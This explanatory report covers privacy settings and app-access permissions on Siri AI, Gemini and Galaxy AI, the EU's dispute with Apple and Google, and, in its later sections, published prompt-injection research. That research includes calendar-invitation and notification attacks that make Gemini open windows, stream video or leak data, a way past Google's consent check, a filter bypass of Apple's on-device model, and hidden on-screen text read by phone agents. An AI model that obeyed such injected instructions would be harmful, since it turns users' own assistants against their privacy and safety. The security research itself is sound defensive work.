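The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had campaigned for such a setting. Klosowski (2026) explains in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that the group was mainly worried about secure messaging apps. People choose these apps so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message, but an AI feature may send the message to a server without the user knowing.

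Limiting Siri took more work before the update. In mid-October, Adorno (2026) told readers of *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* to open each app's page in the Siri settings and turn off "Learn from this App". EFF found that blocking Siri from one app meant changing several switches.

The new list applies only to the owner's phone, so if one member of a group chat excludes the messaging app, another member's Siri can still read the conversation. It also excludes only whole apps, so an owner can't keep Siri out of one private conversation while letting it search the others.

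### What Gemini can read

On Android, the user chooses which services Gemini may use from the list of Connected Apps. Connecting Gmail lets a language model search the mailbox and use what it finds. It doesn't give Google a new copy of the user's email, because Gmail, like Google's other services such as Calendar and Drive, already stores its data on Google's servers.

EFF likes that users have to opt in to these connections, though it finds the menus not very intuitive. The secure messaging app Signal doesn't support the connections, so Gemini can't look up Signal messages directly. Gemini may still see some of those messages in two other ways.

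1. **Notifications.** If the user has turned on Device Assistance, Gemini can read notifications, and these may include the first lines of a Signal message. Gemini also needs Device Assistance for basic jobs such as setting a timer, so EFF expects that most people have it on.
2. **The screen.** A setting called "Use screen and app data" lets the user ask Gemini about whatever the phone is showing, including an open Signal chat.

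Users can turn off either setting only for all apps at once. EFF wants Google to let users choose app by app, as Apple now does. Signal users can also hide message text in Signal's notification settings, so that Gemini can't read it but they can still use timers.

During screen automation, Google aims to limit Gemini to the apps relevant to the task, partly to protect data in other apps. But even a relevant app can show more than the task requires. If the task is to check the price of a pizza, a food app's screens may also show the user's home address, recent orders and part of a card number.

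Google advises against using screen automation for tasks that involve sensitive information. It also warns users to check a conversation before sharing it, because sharing creates a public link and anyone with that link can open it.

### Google's private cloud

Google's counterpart to Apple's servers, Private AI Compute, is meant to process data from the phone in a sealed part of Google's cloud that even Google can't look into. Google's May statement on safety lists it among the technologies that protect proactive features such as Magic Cue, which shows useful details from the user's apps during a call or chat. For example, a user who phones an airline might see their booking. If Magic Cue suggests something to share, the data goes to the other app only when the user taps the suggestion.

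But Google also says that many of its new AI features on Android use the same infrastructure as its other products. That infrastructure protects data from outsiders, but Google doesn't make the same promise that it can't see the data itself. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* criticizes Google for not making clear which protection covers which feature. A Gemini user therefore can't easily tell whether a particular request gets the stronger protection.

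### What Google keeps, and who may see it

A setting called Keep Activity, known until 2025 as Gemini Apps Activity, controls whether Google saves conversations with Gemini to the user's account. Google keeps them for 18 months by default, and EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* lists 3 and 36 months as the alternatives. While the setting is on, Google may use conversations to improve its AI, and human reviewers read some of them. Google has said in its privacy notice that it separates reviewed conversations from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

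Google has said that when the setting is off, it keeps new conversations for up to 72 hours so that Gemini can respond and Google can check for abuse. It doesn't use them to train its models unless the user sends them as feedback.

Until July 2025, turning this setting off also stopped Gemini from using the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps. Google announced that from 7 July Gemini could help with these apps whether the setting was on or off. Many people took the announcement to mean that Google was overriding their choice.

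The change helped people who wanted to make calls by voice without leaving a history. It was worse for those who had relied on the activity setting to keep Gemini out of their messages, because they now also had to disconnect each app. Since then, Keep Activity has controlled what Google saves, and a separate setting, Connected Apps, has controlled what Gemini can use.

**Screenshots.** The Keep Activity setting matters more with screen automation, because Gemini takes screenshots while it operates an app. According to a notice in a test version of the Google app from early 2026, before the feature's release, if Keep Activity is on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Reviewers presumably see only a small share. But a screenshot can reveal far more than a typed request. The request "book a ride to the clinic" gives a reviewer one fact,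 while the ride app's screen may also show the user's name, home address and past trips.

A user who doesn't want strangers to see such images can turn off Keep Activity before starting the task. Deleting the conversation afterwards may be too late if a reviewer already has a copy.

### Samsung's Personal Data Engine

Samsung introduced its Personal Data Engine with the Galaxy S25 in 2025. This software analyses data from the owner's apps to work out habits and preferences, and the analysis happens on the phone. Features such as Now Brief use the results. Now Brief is a daily summary that can combine calendar, weather and sleep information.

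Samsung protects this profile with Knox, its security system. One part of Knox, Knox Vault, stores the most sensitive data, such as encryption keys, in hardware separate from the main processor. Since One UI 8, Samsung has also given apps their own encrypted storage areas, so one app can't open another's sensitive data.

Samsung offers a switch called "Process data only on device", which keeps data for Galaxy AI, Samsung's name for its AI features, on the phone. Turning it on disables features that need a larger model, such as some kinds of photo editing. EFF has asked Apple for a similar option, because Siri AI users can exclude an app but can't keep every request on the phone.

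The switch matters partly because some Galaxy AI features have used Google's models in the cloud since 2024. But it covers Samsung's own features and may not apply to the other assistants on the phone. Google's rules apply when the owner asks Gemini to summarise an email. If Bixby uses Perplexity to search the web, the question has to leave the phone, sometimes with the owner's location.

Perplexity's own assistant can read Samsung apps such as Notes and Calendar, and it uses models that run on servers. When it answers a question about a note, it presumably sends the note's text to those servers. Knox protects the note while it is stored on the phone, but not after an approved assistant has sent it elsewhere.

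A Galaxy owner may therefore have to check three companies' settings to learn where one calendar entry can go.

### Where to find the switches

| Switch | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps | iPhone: Settings > Siri | Keeps Siri out of the chosen apps |
| Turn Off Siri | iPhone: Settings > Siri | Turns Siri off and deletes the request transcripts stored on the phone |
| Help Apple Improve Search | iPhone: Settings > Search | When off, limits Apple's storage of searches |
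| Improve Siri & Dictation | iPhone: Settings > Privacy & Security > Analytics & Improvements | When off, stops Apple from collecting recordings for review |
| Connected Apps | Gemini: Settings > Personal Intelligence | Disconnects services one by one; turning off Device Assistance here stops notification reading |
| Use screen and app data | Gemini: Settings > Device controls > Screen context | When off, stops Gemini from answering questions about the screen |
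| Keep Activity | Gemini: activity page | When off, stops long-term storage and most human review |
| Process data only on device | Galaxy: Settings > Galaxy AI | Keeps data for Samsung's AI features on the phone |

The permission to operate other apps' screens is separate from all of these. An iPhone owner who finds Siri AI too intrusive can turn it off and go back to Siri Classic, which doesn't send requests to Private Cloud Compute.

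### One message, the whole history

To plan the watch party in Apple's June demonstration, Siri needed one old message that mentioned coconut cookies. It could find that message only because it had permission to search the presenter's whole Messages history. That permission also covers every message that arrives later.

Phones already offer narrower permissions to ordinary apps. On an iPhone, an app can open a picker that lets the user share selected photos instead of the whole library. Android has added a similar picker for contacts and can share the phone's location with an app only while the app is in use. A picker works because the user knows which item to choose, but people often ask an assistant to find a message because they don't know where it is.

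The model usually receives much less data than the software can search. If the search for cookies returns five messages, the software can give the model only those five, which limits what leaves the phone during an ordinary request. But the model also helps determine what the software searches for. If the model misinterprets the request or follows instructions hidden in an email, it could search the same history for a passport number, and the permission would cover that search too.

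Encryption doesn't control what an assistant does with the data it can read. End-to-end encryption stops the messaging company from reading a text in transit, but the recipient's phone must decrypt the text to display it, and an assistant with access can then read it. Private Cloud Compute likewise protects a request from Apple's staff and from intruders on the server. Neither protection stops the assistant from copying a friend's medical news into a party invitation. Apple itself cites the danger of hijacked assistants when it argues against giving its rivals equally deep access in the EU.

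Phone makers could narrow these permissions without making the user find the message first. An assistant could search only conversations with the people named in a request, or only the past month's messages, and ask before searching more. For "the restaurant Priya recommended", it would start with Priya's messages and wouldn't read those from the user's doctor without asking. None of the three companies offers a setting like this, so for now users have to decide app by app what the assistant can read. Excluding a banking or health app makes little difference to users who never ask the assistant about it, but excluding Messages makes the new assistants much less useful.

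## Which assistants may act inside other apps?

Before an assistant can ask its user to confirm an action in an app, the operating system has to let it reach that app. Android lets only approved assistants call the functions that apps declare, and Google lets only an assistant preloaded by the phone's maker operate apps through the screen. On the iPhone, only Apple's software can run the actions that other apps declare. The European Union wants both companies to give rival assistants access. It has ordered Google to do so by August 2027. Apple has responded to the same law by keeping Siri AI off European iPhones.

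### Declaring a function on Android

To let an assistant reorder a coffee, the coffee app's developer describes the reordering function in a file inside the app. When the user installs the app, Android adds this description to an index on the phone, which approved assistants can search.

Android 17 gives developers finer control over when a function is available. An app can register a function while it is running and withdraw it later, according to *AppFunctionManager*, a page in Google's Android Developers reference. An app can also tie a function to one screen, so the coffee app could offer "apply a voucher" only while the checkout page is open.

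Declaring a function doesn't guarantee that Gemini will use it. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* tells developers who want to publish functions with Gemini to apply for a preview programme. In February, McCullough wrote that Gemini could already use functions for calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several makers.

### Which assistants can call a function

An app can always run its own functions. To run another app's, it needs one of two system permissions, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS or EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_SYSTEM. Judging by its name, the second is for parts of Android itself.

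The most detailed public account of the first comes from the developer utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code in March 2026, before Android 17 came out. In that code, any app can request the permission, but Android also checks the app against an allowlist. Each entry gives an app's name and signing certificate, so an impostor that copied Gemini's name would fail the check. The list can change without a new version of Android. Google presumably maintains it on most phones, which would let Google add or remove an assistant remotely.

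Android's formal rules used to be stricter. Only preinstalled assistants could hold the permission until an older change to Android's code, Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*, opened it to any privileged system app. The allowlist makes it technically easy to add an outside assistant, but the European Commission still describes these functions as reserved for Google's own services.

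When Gemini calls the coffee app's reorder function, the code that utzcoz analysed goes through these steps:

1. Android checks that the caller is the app it claims to be.
2. On a phone managed by an employer, it checks the employer's policy.
3. It checks the caller's permission and whether the caller has access to the coffee app.
4. It checks that the function is switched on.
5. It starts the coffee app's code and passes on the call.

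The checks are deterministic, so no instruction hidden in an email can add an assistant to the allowlist. But none of them involves asking the user about this particular coffee order. Once Gemini has passed them, any confirmation has to come from Gemini or the coffee app. On the iPhone, the system evaluates the risk at this point and may ask the user to confirm.

### What the app learns, and who can refuse

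The coffee app receives the caller's name and signing details with the request, so its developer can accept calls from one assistant and reject another's. The request can also indicate whether the user just asked for the action or a schedule triggered it, although the assistant fills in that information itself. utzcoz lists nothing that shows the app whether the user has already confirmed the order, so a cautious developer has to ask again.

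Developers can also leave a function undeclared or switch it off. But according to older Android code hosted by the e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, apps couldn't opt out of calls from certain system packages with a "trusted" permission. The current reference page doesn't mention this permission.

Users can also refuse access, but they may have to look for the setting. Android tracks access separately for each pair of assistant and app. According to the Android Developers reference, an app's functions are set to "always allow" by default unless its developer has declared that the app supports user control. An approved assistant may therefore already have access to the coffee app if the user has never opened the system settings. The reference lists this declaration under version 37.2, an update to Android 17, and says that a future release will ignore it, presumably because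 Google intends to make user control standard for every app by then.

Android also keeps a record of these calls. In the March code, the record lasts seven days and includes the assistant, the app, the time and a link to the conversation, but not the function called or its arguments. An owner with access to the record could see that Gemini had contacted the coffee app at 9:14, but would have to open the conversation to find out what it had ordered.

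### Computer Control

Gemini's screen automation runs on a part of Android called Computer Control. Google still calls Computer Control "upcoming" in its developer documentation, although Gemini's screen automation has been in beta since March. On the same page, Google tells developers that AppFunctions leaves them "fully in control", while Computer Control gives control to the preloaded assistant.

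In the version that utzcoz examined, an assistant needs a permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Android gives only to apps signed with certificates it already recognises. This rule is stricter than the one for AppFunctions because the assistant can see everything on the app's screen.

The user must also consent through a pop-up. The assistant must name the apps it wants to operate, and the phone must be unlocked when the session starts. In the stricter of the code's two modes, Android blocks every other app. In both modes, it blocks its own permission screen, so an assistant can't tap "Allow" for itself.

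These rules limit where the assistant can tap, but they apply equally to "Add to cart" and "Place order". utzcoz also describes no way for the coffee app to block assistants or identify which one is tapping.

It isn't entirely clear which assistants count as preloaded. A Galaxy phone comes with both Gemini and Bixby, and Google's wording could cover both, but the Commission says Computer Control is currently reserved for Google's services. An assistant the owner installs from an app store, as one Galaxy reviewer had to do with Perplexity, doesn't qualify under either description.

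### On the iPhone, only the system runs App Intents

Only Apple's own features, such as Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts, can run another company's App Intents. A rival assistant can declare its own App Intents, which let Siri open it, and it can open other apps through links. A user can also build a shortcut that takes text from a rival chatbot and passes it to a messaging app, but the user chooses the steps in advance and iOS runs them.

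Every call to an app goes through iOS, so Apple can apply its lock-screen rules and Siri's risk evaluation before the app's code starts. Rival assistants can't make these calls, so they can't skip a confirmation. But this also prevents a company with a more careful assistant than Siri from offering iPhone owners the same abilities.

### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other developers free access to the operating system features that its own services use. It also allows the gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system.

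Apple announced on 8 June that it would withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU but still offer it on Macs and its Vision headset. The Apple Watch would not get it either, because Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. The Commission has designated Apple's phone and tablet operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's, which probably explains the difference.

Apple argues that the EU's interpretation of the law would force it to open the phone to any assistant the day Siri AI launched. Such an assistant could read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continued oversight. Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected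 this plan too.

The European Commission disputes that the law stopped Apple. In its *EU Citizens Q&A*, it says that nothing in the DMA prohibits the launch and that Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply, "beyond asking for an exemption" of 18 months or more. It argues that an exemption would be illegal and might entrench Apple in a new market. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who turned Apple's argument against it by saying that the company had failed to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

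The two accounts are compatible. Apple calls the 18 months a gradual rollout and the Commission calls them an exemption, but under both, Siri AI would have been able to do things its rivals could not.

Apple has a good reason to want more time. Prompt injection remains unsolved, and a hijacked assistant could expose the owner's friends as well as the owner. A person who taps "Allow" for a new assistant can't judge how well its maker has protected it. Granting access gradually would let Apple find faults while they affected few people.

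The Commission has a good reason to refuse. People who had used Siri AI for 18 months, and whose favourite apps had adapted to it, might never try another assistant. Apple would also decide when the period ended. The law doesn't stop Apple from building the intermediary first and launching Siri AI alongside it, though European users would then wait longer for both.

Apple's decision to release Siri AI on European Macs also weakens its security argument a little, because Mac owners can already let other companies' software control their apps through the accessibility settings. Apple could reply that a phone holds more private data and that Macs have always been more open.

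The legal standard is in dispute. A Commission official compared the rules to a speed limit, which a police officer can't waive for a driver. A Euronews commentary (2026) objected that speed limits are fixed, while the Commission can keep changing the measures the DMA relies on.

### Where the talks with Apple stand

Relations between Apple and the European Commission have improved since June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Apple's Tim Cook and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on 30 June. By late October, Apple was also calling the talks constructive.

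As of December 2026, Siri AI has no launch date on European iPhones. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) relayed an estimate by Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that the launch was at least about five months away, which would mean March 2027 at the earliest. In November, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) guessed that it would arrive in the spring with iOS 27.5. The article also speculates that Siri AI isn't finished and that the dispute gave Apple a convenient excuse.

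### What the EU has ordered Google to do

The Commission took a different approach with Google, whose assistant was already available in Europe. On 16 July, it adopted a binding decision on how Google must open Android to other assistants. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, including AppFunctions, Computer Control and changes to phone settings. Google must also let rival assistants act in some of its own apps, such as Gmail, Calendar, Messages and Phone.

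Rival assistants will get access for free, and Google can't require them to be the phone's default to get it. Users will choose which assistants can use each feature. The obligation also covers Android phones from other makers, so Samsung can customise its phones but can't block access.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying assistants |
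| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and begin accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

None of these deadlines has passed, so the decision has not yet given European users any new abilities. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that EU courts can review the decision and that proceedings of this kind don't lead to fines. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission could open a separate investigation, which can end in a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

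Google opposes the decision, warning that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*).

The Commission partly accepted the safety concern. For five features, including AppFunctions and Computer Control, Google may require an assistant to meet standards of privacy, security and integrity before it gets access. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants, and each assessment must finish within four weeks.

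Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises this arrangement because Google will help decide which of its competitors qualify. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant given consistent evidence of practices that could harm users. One condition is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is difficult for a regulator to measure.

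According to the analysis, the decision is also hard to reconcile with an earlier Apple decision on connected devices such as watches and headphones. In that earlier case, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper couldn't choose who benefited from access or exclude companies merely because it didn't trust them. The most likely explanation given in the analysis is that the Commission considers assistants that act for people riskier than headphones. That view would support part of Apple's argument, but not its request for a head start.

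### Could the phone admit rivals and still ask the questions?

If apps declare their functions to iOS, it could run the same risk evaluation on a call from a rival's model as on one from Siri's, and a hidden instruction that took over the rival's model couldn't stop iOS from asking the user to confirm. Apple Pay already works similarly, since any shop's app can request a payment but only the iPhone can show the payment sheet. Apple's Trusted System Agent may follow the same principle, but Apple hasn't explained how it would handle confirmations.

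Android would need a new check, because it currently lets the assistant or the app decide whether to ask the user before each action. The consent that the Commission describes covers the use of a feature, not a particular order. If ten companies qualified, users could face ten different policies on when to ask for confirmation. Google could prevent this by having Android itself ask the user before the riskiest functions run, whichever assistant calls them, including Gemini.

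A check that depends on context, such as whether the model has just read untrusted content, would be harder to give rivals. A rival's model might have read a hostile web page on its own company's servers, where iOS couldn't detect it. iOS would then have to rely on the rival's report or always treat the model as having read untrusted content. If it did the latter, the rival's users would get more confirmation requests than Siri's users, and many might switch back to Siri. The Commission's decision on Android forbids extra "user friction" of this kind, at least where it isn't needed for security.

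Confirmations also do little to protect private data that has already left the phone. To find a restaurant in the user's messages, a rival assistant might copy those messages to its maker's servers, where Apple's protections don't apply. European privacy law would still apply, but it mostly punishes misuse afterwards. This is the best argument for certifying assistants before they get access. But examiners can only certify the version they test, and the maker may replace the underlying model a month later.

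Screen automation is the hardest case because a rival's model would have to recognise when to stop, as Gemini's apparently does now. A careless rival could spend its users' money, but Google doesn't guarantee that Gemini will stop either. Any test Google sets for rivals on this point should therefore apply to Gemini too.

Regulators could check for equal treatment by giving the gatekeeper's assistant and a rival's the same requests in the same circumstances, then comparing how often the phone prompts the user. Equal treatment would be easier to verify than whether an assistant is "adequately hardened". On the iPhone, testers would have to infer Apple's unpublished rule from the results.

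## How can a message or invitation take control of an assistant?

A stranger can take control of an assistant by sending text that the assistant reads while doing something else for its user. Researchers have used calendar invitations or chat messages to make Gemini delete appointments, open windows and start a video call. Google says it has fixed the flaws they reported. There is no public evidence that criminals have done the same to a phone assistant, though a victim could easily mistake such an attack for an ordinary error.

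### From an invitation to an action

Suppose a stranger wants to delete an appointment from someone's calendar. Four things have to happen.

1. **Delivery.** The stranger sends a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. Depending on the user's settings, the calendar may add the event before the user has responded.
2. **Retrieval.** Later, the user asks what is on this week. The assistant's software fetches the week's events, including the stranger's, and gives their titles to the model.
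3. **A changed plan.** The model now has the user's question and the stranger's instructions in the same sequence of text. If it treats both as part of its task, it plans to delete an event as well as list them.
4. **Action.** The model outputs a call to the function that deletes events. The software runs the call, because the user has let the assistant manage the calendar.

The attack fails if any of these steps fails. The stranger needs the user's email address, but not a password or physical access to the phone. The user only has to ask the assistant about their week.

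Apple points out that hostile text can reach the model in the initial request, as when an app attaches the user's calendar, or later, in the result of a function the model calls. The second case is harder to plan for because nobody knows at the start which emails or posts the model will read.

### Wrong details or a wrong action

Apple's engineers call it *data poisoning* when an injection changes the details of an action the user asked for, such as who receives a message. They call it *action poisoning* when the injection makes the assistant take a different action, such as leaking an email instead of summarising it.

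Users are more likely to notice action poisoning than data poisoning, because the assistant does something they never asked for. A question about deleting photos would seem odd to someone who had only asked about the weather. With data poisoning, the user expects the action, so they can notice the attack only if they spot a wrong name or number.

Apple's two terms cover actions, but an injection can also cause harm by changing what the assistant tells its user. If an assistant reads out a fake message from the user's manager, the user may do what the attacker wants without the assistant taking any action.

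### The calendar-invitation study

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) reports the most detailed public tests of a phone assistant. Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen are academic researchers in Israel, and Or Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. They attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the older Google Assistant, which by then also ran on Gemini. They used only their own accounts and didn't try every attack on every assistant.

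Researchers found that an attacker could send instructions to an assistant through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The instructions could be in an email's subject, an event's title or a file's name, so the user didn't have to open anything. Most of the demonstrations they describe began with a calendar invitation.

Google Calendar lets users show all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those they have responded to by email. The researchers expected most people to keep the default setting. The stricter settings help less against people the user knows, and the researchers list a boss, a spouse and a former friend among the possible attackers.

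**How the text got past Google's barriers.** Google's assistant used a central model to plan each task and assign parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for Calendar and one for Google Home, which controls connected appliances. The agents couldn't start one another, and each kept its working text private. In principle, a hostile invitation that reached the calendar agent therefore couldn't control the windows in the user's home.

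But the calendar agent had to report the user's events to the central model, and its report included the hostile title. The title contained an instruction for the central model to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thank you", and only then use another agent. In the demonstrations, the user asked about upcoming meetings, got an answer and thanked Gemini, which then opened the windows.

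The paper sorts 14 attack scenarios into five classes. The researchers ran 11 of them. They argued that phishing and a self-spreading worm would work by the same methods, and they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration for disinformation.

| Threat class | Outcome | Basis | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive replies | Demonstrated | High |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam in replies | Demonstrated | Medium |
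| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Argued | Very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Earlier work | Low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Automatic agent invocation | Turning on a boiler | Demonstrated | High |
| Automatic agent invocation | Switching on lights | Demonstrated | High |
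| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Locating the user | Demonstrated | High |
| Automatic app invocation | Streaming video of the user | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | Leaking meetings | Demonstrated | Very high |
| Automatic app invocation | Leaking emails | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | A worm | Argued | Critical |

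Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation, while long-term memory poisoning changes what Gemini has saved about the user, which affects later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that reads the hostile text also takes the harmful action. For example, the calendar agent read an invitation and then deleted a different event. The other two classes extend the attack, one to another of Gemini's agents and one to other apps on the phone.

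This last class of attack worked only on Android, where Gemini could open apps. In one demonstration, Gemini opened the Zoom app, joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user. In others, it opened a web address the researchers controlled. Their server could then estimate the phone's location from its internet address, but only to the level of a town or neighbourhood.

Gemini could also attach private data to the web address. In the calendar test, the address included the titles of six meetings. In the email test, it included only the subject of one email, so "leaking emails" may overstate the result, although a subject line can reveal a diagnosis or a job offer.

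**How the researchers rated the risk.** They adapted a method that car makers use for cybersecurity. The impact of each attack is its worst score for financial, operational, safety or privacy harm. The likelihood is an average of six scores from 0 to 3:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree
- opportunity: 3, because the attacker can strike at any time
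- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the user's email address
- preparation: 3, for less than a day's work
- user interaction: 2, because the user only has to make a common request

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Phishing scored lower because the victim also has to enter their details. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71 per cent) were rated high, very high or critical, although the paper gives the figure as 73 per cent.

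"Very likely" here describes how easy an attack would be, not how often attacks happen. The impact scores also depend on circumstances. The researchers treated a deleted appointment as a minor harm because the user can put it back, but a user who doesn't notice could miss a hospital visit.

**Google's response.** The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it extended confirmations to more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of web addresses and improved the software that detects injections. It then reran the original attacks and many variations. Google calls the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

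Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They reasoned that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, powerful computers and months of preparation. They didn't test this, and Google's actual defences weren't identical to the ones they considered.

The researchers also expected attacks that need no request from the user. They pointed to Apple's notification summaries, which a model writes as messages arrive. They also described how an attacker could put instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps, which could affect anyone who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat nearby. The paper doesn't report tests of either idea.

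### Getting around the fixes

On 17 August 2025, the same month as the paper, SafeBreach reported a new set of attacks to Google. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes how Yair got past the new defences with phone notifications.

Notifications are easier to exploit than a calendar. Anyone who can make a message appear on the phone, whether through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or Instagram, can attempt the attack. It begins when the user asks Gemini to read out their notifications, as a driver might. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack doesn't require a malicious app on the phone.

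In the simplest version, the message changed only what Gemini said. Yair made Gemini announce a fake WhatsApp message, attributed to a real person, that asked the user to upload work documents to a shared folder. The attacker didn't need to know whom the user trusted, because Gemini could take a real name from the user's other notifications. A stranger could therefore send the same text to thousands of people, and each would hear it attributed to someone they knew.

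Making Gemini act was harder. When Yair tried the old method of delaying an instruction until the user said "thanks", Gemini refused every time, so Google's fix had worked against the attack it was meant to stop. But Gemini would still open a window if it first asked the user and the user said yes. Yair concluded that Google's software was checking whether the user's reply made sense as a response to Gemini's last output.

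The new attack made Gemini ask two questions at once, one in a form the user wouldn't notice. The user said yes to the harmless question, and the software treated that answer as consent to the other. This again let Yair open windows and start a video call. For the video call, Yair changed the test phone's settings to simulate one part of the attack, which made that demonstration less realistic than the others.

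Yair could now also save a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory and create a task that read out the user's recent messages every evening. Both had failed in the earlier research. According to SafeBreach, the memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message sent to a phone could also affect Gemini on the same person's tablet or speaker.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its classifier, a program that tries to recognise hostile text, stopped these attacks. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks against real users.

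SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported in January that another security company, Miggo, had found a way to attack Gemini by putting instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings and put the summary into a new calendar event, which exposed it to the attacker. According to SC Media, Google confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it.

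In Nassi and colleagues' tests, private data left through a web address, and Google responded by checking addresses more strictly. That check would not stop Miggo's attack, because the data never left Google's own calendar service. Assistants routinely create events, and people often share their calendars.

Google doesn't expect this series of discoveries and fixes to end soon. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's AI security team that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that can be solved once, because the use of agents is growing and they read a wide range of content.

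### RSAC's test of Apple's model

Researchers have published much less about Apple's assistants. The closest test is by RSAC, the organisation behind a large annual security conference. It tested the small language model that runs on the iPhone itself, which Apple lets developers use in their own apps.

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attempt to make the model carry out a task the attacker chooses. The attack had to get past the model's training and the filters that the researchers believe check its input and output. The researchers steered the model with input that looks like gibberish to people, and they disguised text to hide it from the filters. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials with random prompts.

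In RSAC's published example, the model insults the user. RSAC says an attacker could use the same technique to manipulate any data an app gives the model, such as health records in a fitness app, but it doesn't describe having done this. It estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps that the attack could affect. The estimate is rough and based on the number of App Store reviews and a guess that 0.5 to 5 per cent of customers write one.

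RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4. When RSAC published its findings in April 2026, AppleInsider noted that Apple hadn't explained what it had changed. RSAC had seen no sign of attackers using the technique.

RSAC tested the model and its filters, not Siri AI, which Apple released 11 months after RSAC's report. Siri AI can send requests to larger models on Apple's servers, and iOS evaluates the risk of an action before an app's code runs. RSAC's published example involves only text, not an action. RSAC's result therefore can't be used to estimate how often Siri AI would obey a hostile email, and Apple's fix doesn't show that Siri AI is safe from one.

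heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* says the attacks exploited Apple's practice of trying weaker models on the device before larger ones in the cloud. This may still be relevant to Siri AI, which also handles some requests on the phone. If a small model is easier to mislead, keeping a request on the phone could protect the user's privacy but make an injection more likely to succeed.

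### Text on the screen

An assistant that operates apps through their screens has to read whatever those screens show. In July, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* with five open-source systems that control Android phones: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a computer connected to the phone. It takes a screenshot, sends it to a model and carries out the tap or typing the model chooses.

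The researchers assumed that the phone's owner had installed a malicious app, and they designed seven attacks that the app could carry out. Every system was vulnerable to at least six of them. In one attack, the app covered the screen with a fake login page for WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app. All five systems tried to enter the user's login details there in all 20 trials.

Another attack used text too faint for a person to see, which the app placed over the screen in an almost transparent layer. The researchers tested six models with the text at five levels of opacity, from 2 to 20 per cent. They consider text below about 5 per cent invisible in normal use. At every level, each model read the text in at least 18 of 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro read it every time.

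In these trials, the text was a harmless sentence, and the researchers counted a trial as a success if the model could read it. The results don't show how often a model would obey a hidden instruction.

Other parts of the study come closer to showing that. In one example, the user asked AppAgent to send a message to Alice. Faint text on the screen made AppAgent wait, which gave the malicious app time to alter the next screenshot. AppAgent then typed the attacker's text instead of the user's message. Apple would call this data poisoning. Because of a flaw in AppAgent, part of that text ran as a command on the connected computer. Four of the five systems had this flaw, and the researchers exploited it in every trial.

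There are several reasons why these results may not apply to the assistants that come with a phone:

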